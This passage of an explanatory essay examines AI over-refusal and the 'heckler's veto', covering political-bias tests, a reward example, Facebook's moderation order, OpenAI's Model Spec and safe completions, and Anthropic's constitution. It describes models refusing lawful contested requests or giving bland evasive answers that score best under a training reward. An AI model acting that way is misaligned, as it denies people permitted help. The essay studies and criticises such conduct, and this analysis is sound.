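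Paired political prompts come closer to testing for a heckler's veto. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic gives a model the same task from opposing political positions, such as writing an essay for each side of a dispute, and compares how fully the model helps. OpenAI varies the political slant of questions on the same topic and counts unjustified refusal as a kind of bias. Both companies use AI models to grade the answers, which is inexpensive but could miss a bias the grader shares. A model that refuses both sides is also even-handed, so a developer has to check the overall refusal rate too.

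Measuring over-refusal helps only if the results affect training. In the earlier example of an argument against a church's teaching on divorce, a model trained under the one-objection rule scored −0.02 for a frank answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0.22 for a bland paragraph. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.3 whenever the model fails to do something its rules allow. If the penalty covers only open refusals, the refusal falls to −0.2, but the bland paragraph still scores highest, and it hardly helps the requester more than a refusal would. If the penalty also covers evasions, the bland paragraph falls to −0.08, so the frank answer scores highest and the model learns to give it.

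### Applying the rules before counting the reactions

The most direct protection is to decide whether an item or answer breaks a written rule before considering how people have reacted to it. If it breaks no rule, reactions can still influence smaller decisions, such as whether to add a warning. This follows the courts' principle that an audience's anger doesn't make protected speech unprotected.

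Facebook uses a version of this order for legal notices. Its reviewers first check the content against the company's own standards, and consider the law only if the content passes. Facebook acted on roughly 30,300 defamation notices in the first half of 2025, but it restricted content as illegal in response to only 358 of them. In the other cases it removed the content for breaking company policy. This may be because people often describe an ordinary violation, such as harassment, as defamation. But a broad company rule also makes it easy to find a reason for removal, and the effects can be wider, because the Community Standards apply everywhere, while Facebook may restrict illegal content only in the country whose law it breaks.

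Some AI developers' written rules also protect contested requests. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to be objective by default, but to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion when a user wants them. A model that refused to present a lawful argument only because many people dislike it would violate that instruction.

OpenAI also introduced *safe completions* in August 2025. This training method focuses on whether the model's answer is safe instead of whether to accept a risky request, so the model can give general information and leave out a dangerous detail. Zheng and colleagues found that users tend to prefer such partial answers to flat refusals. The method suits a chemistry question better than a protest flyer, though, because a flyer with its criticism removed is useless to the person who asked for it.

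Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, sets firm rules for only a few high-stakes matters and otherwise explains what Claude should weigh. Anthropic believes excessive caution has real downsides, so the value of an answer counts. But it also wants Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic. A company's reputation can suffer because its model did something wrong or because an angry group dislikes a lawful answer. Unless Claude distinguishes between these causes, expected complaints can again influence its decisions.

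Written rules also don't help if complaints decide what the rules are. Suppose a government's supporters protest about satirical flyers, and a developer responds by banning flyers about any head of state. The model then applies a published rule to every leader and passes a test with paired prompts. But the protesters still get what they wanted, and people who want flyers about other leaders can't get them either. A developer could make this easier to detect by publishing each rule change with its date, the reason for it, and who asked for it.
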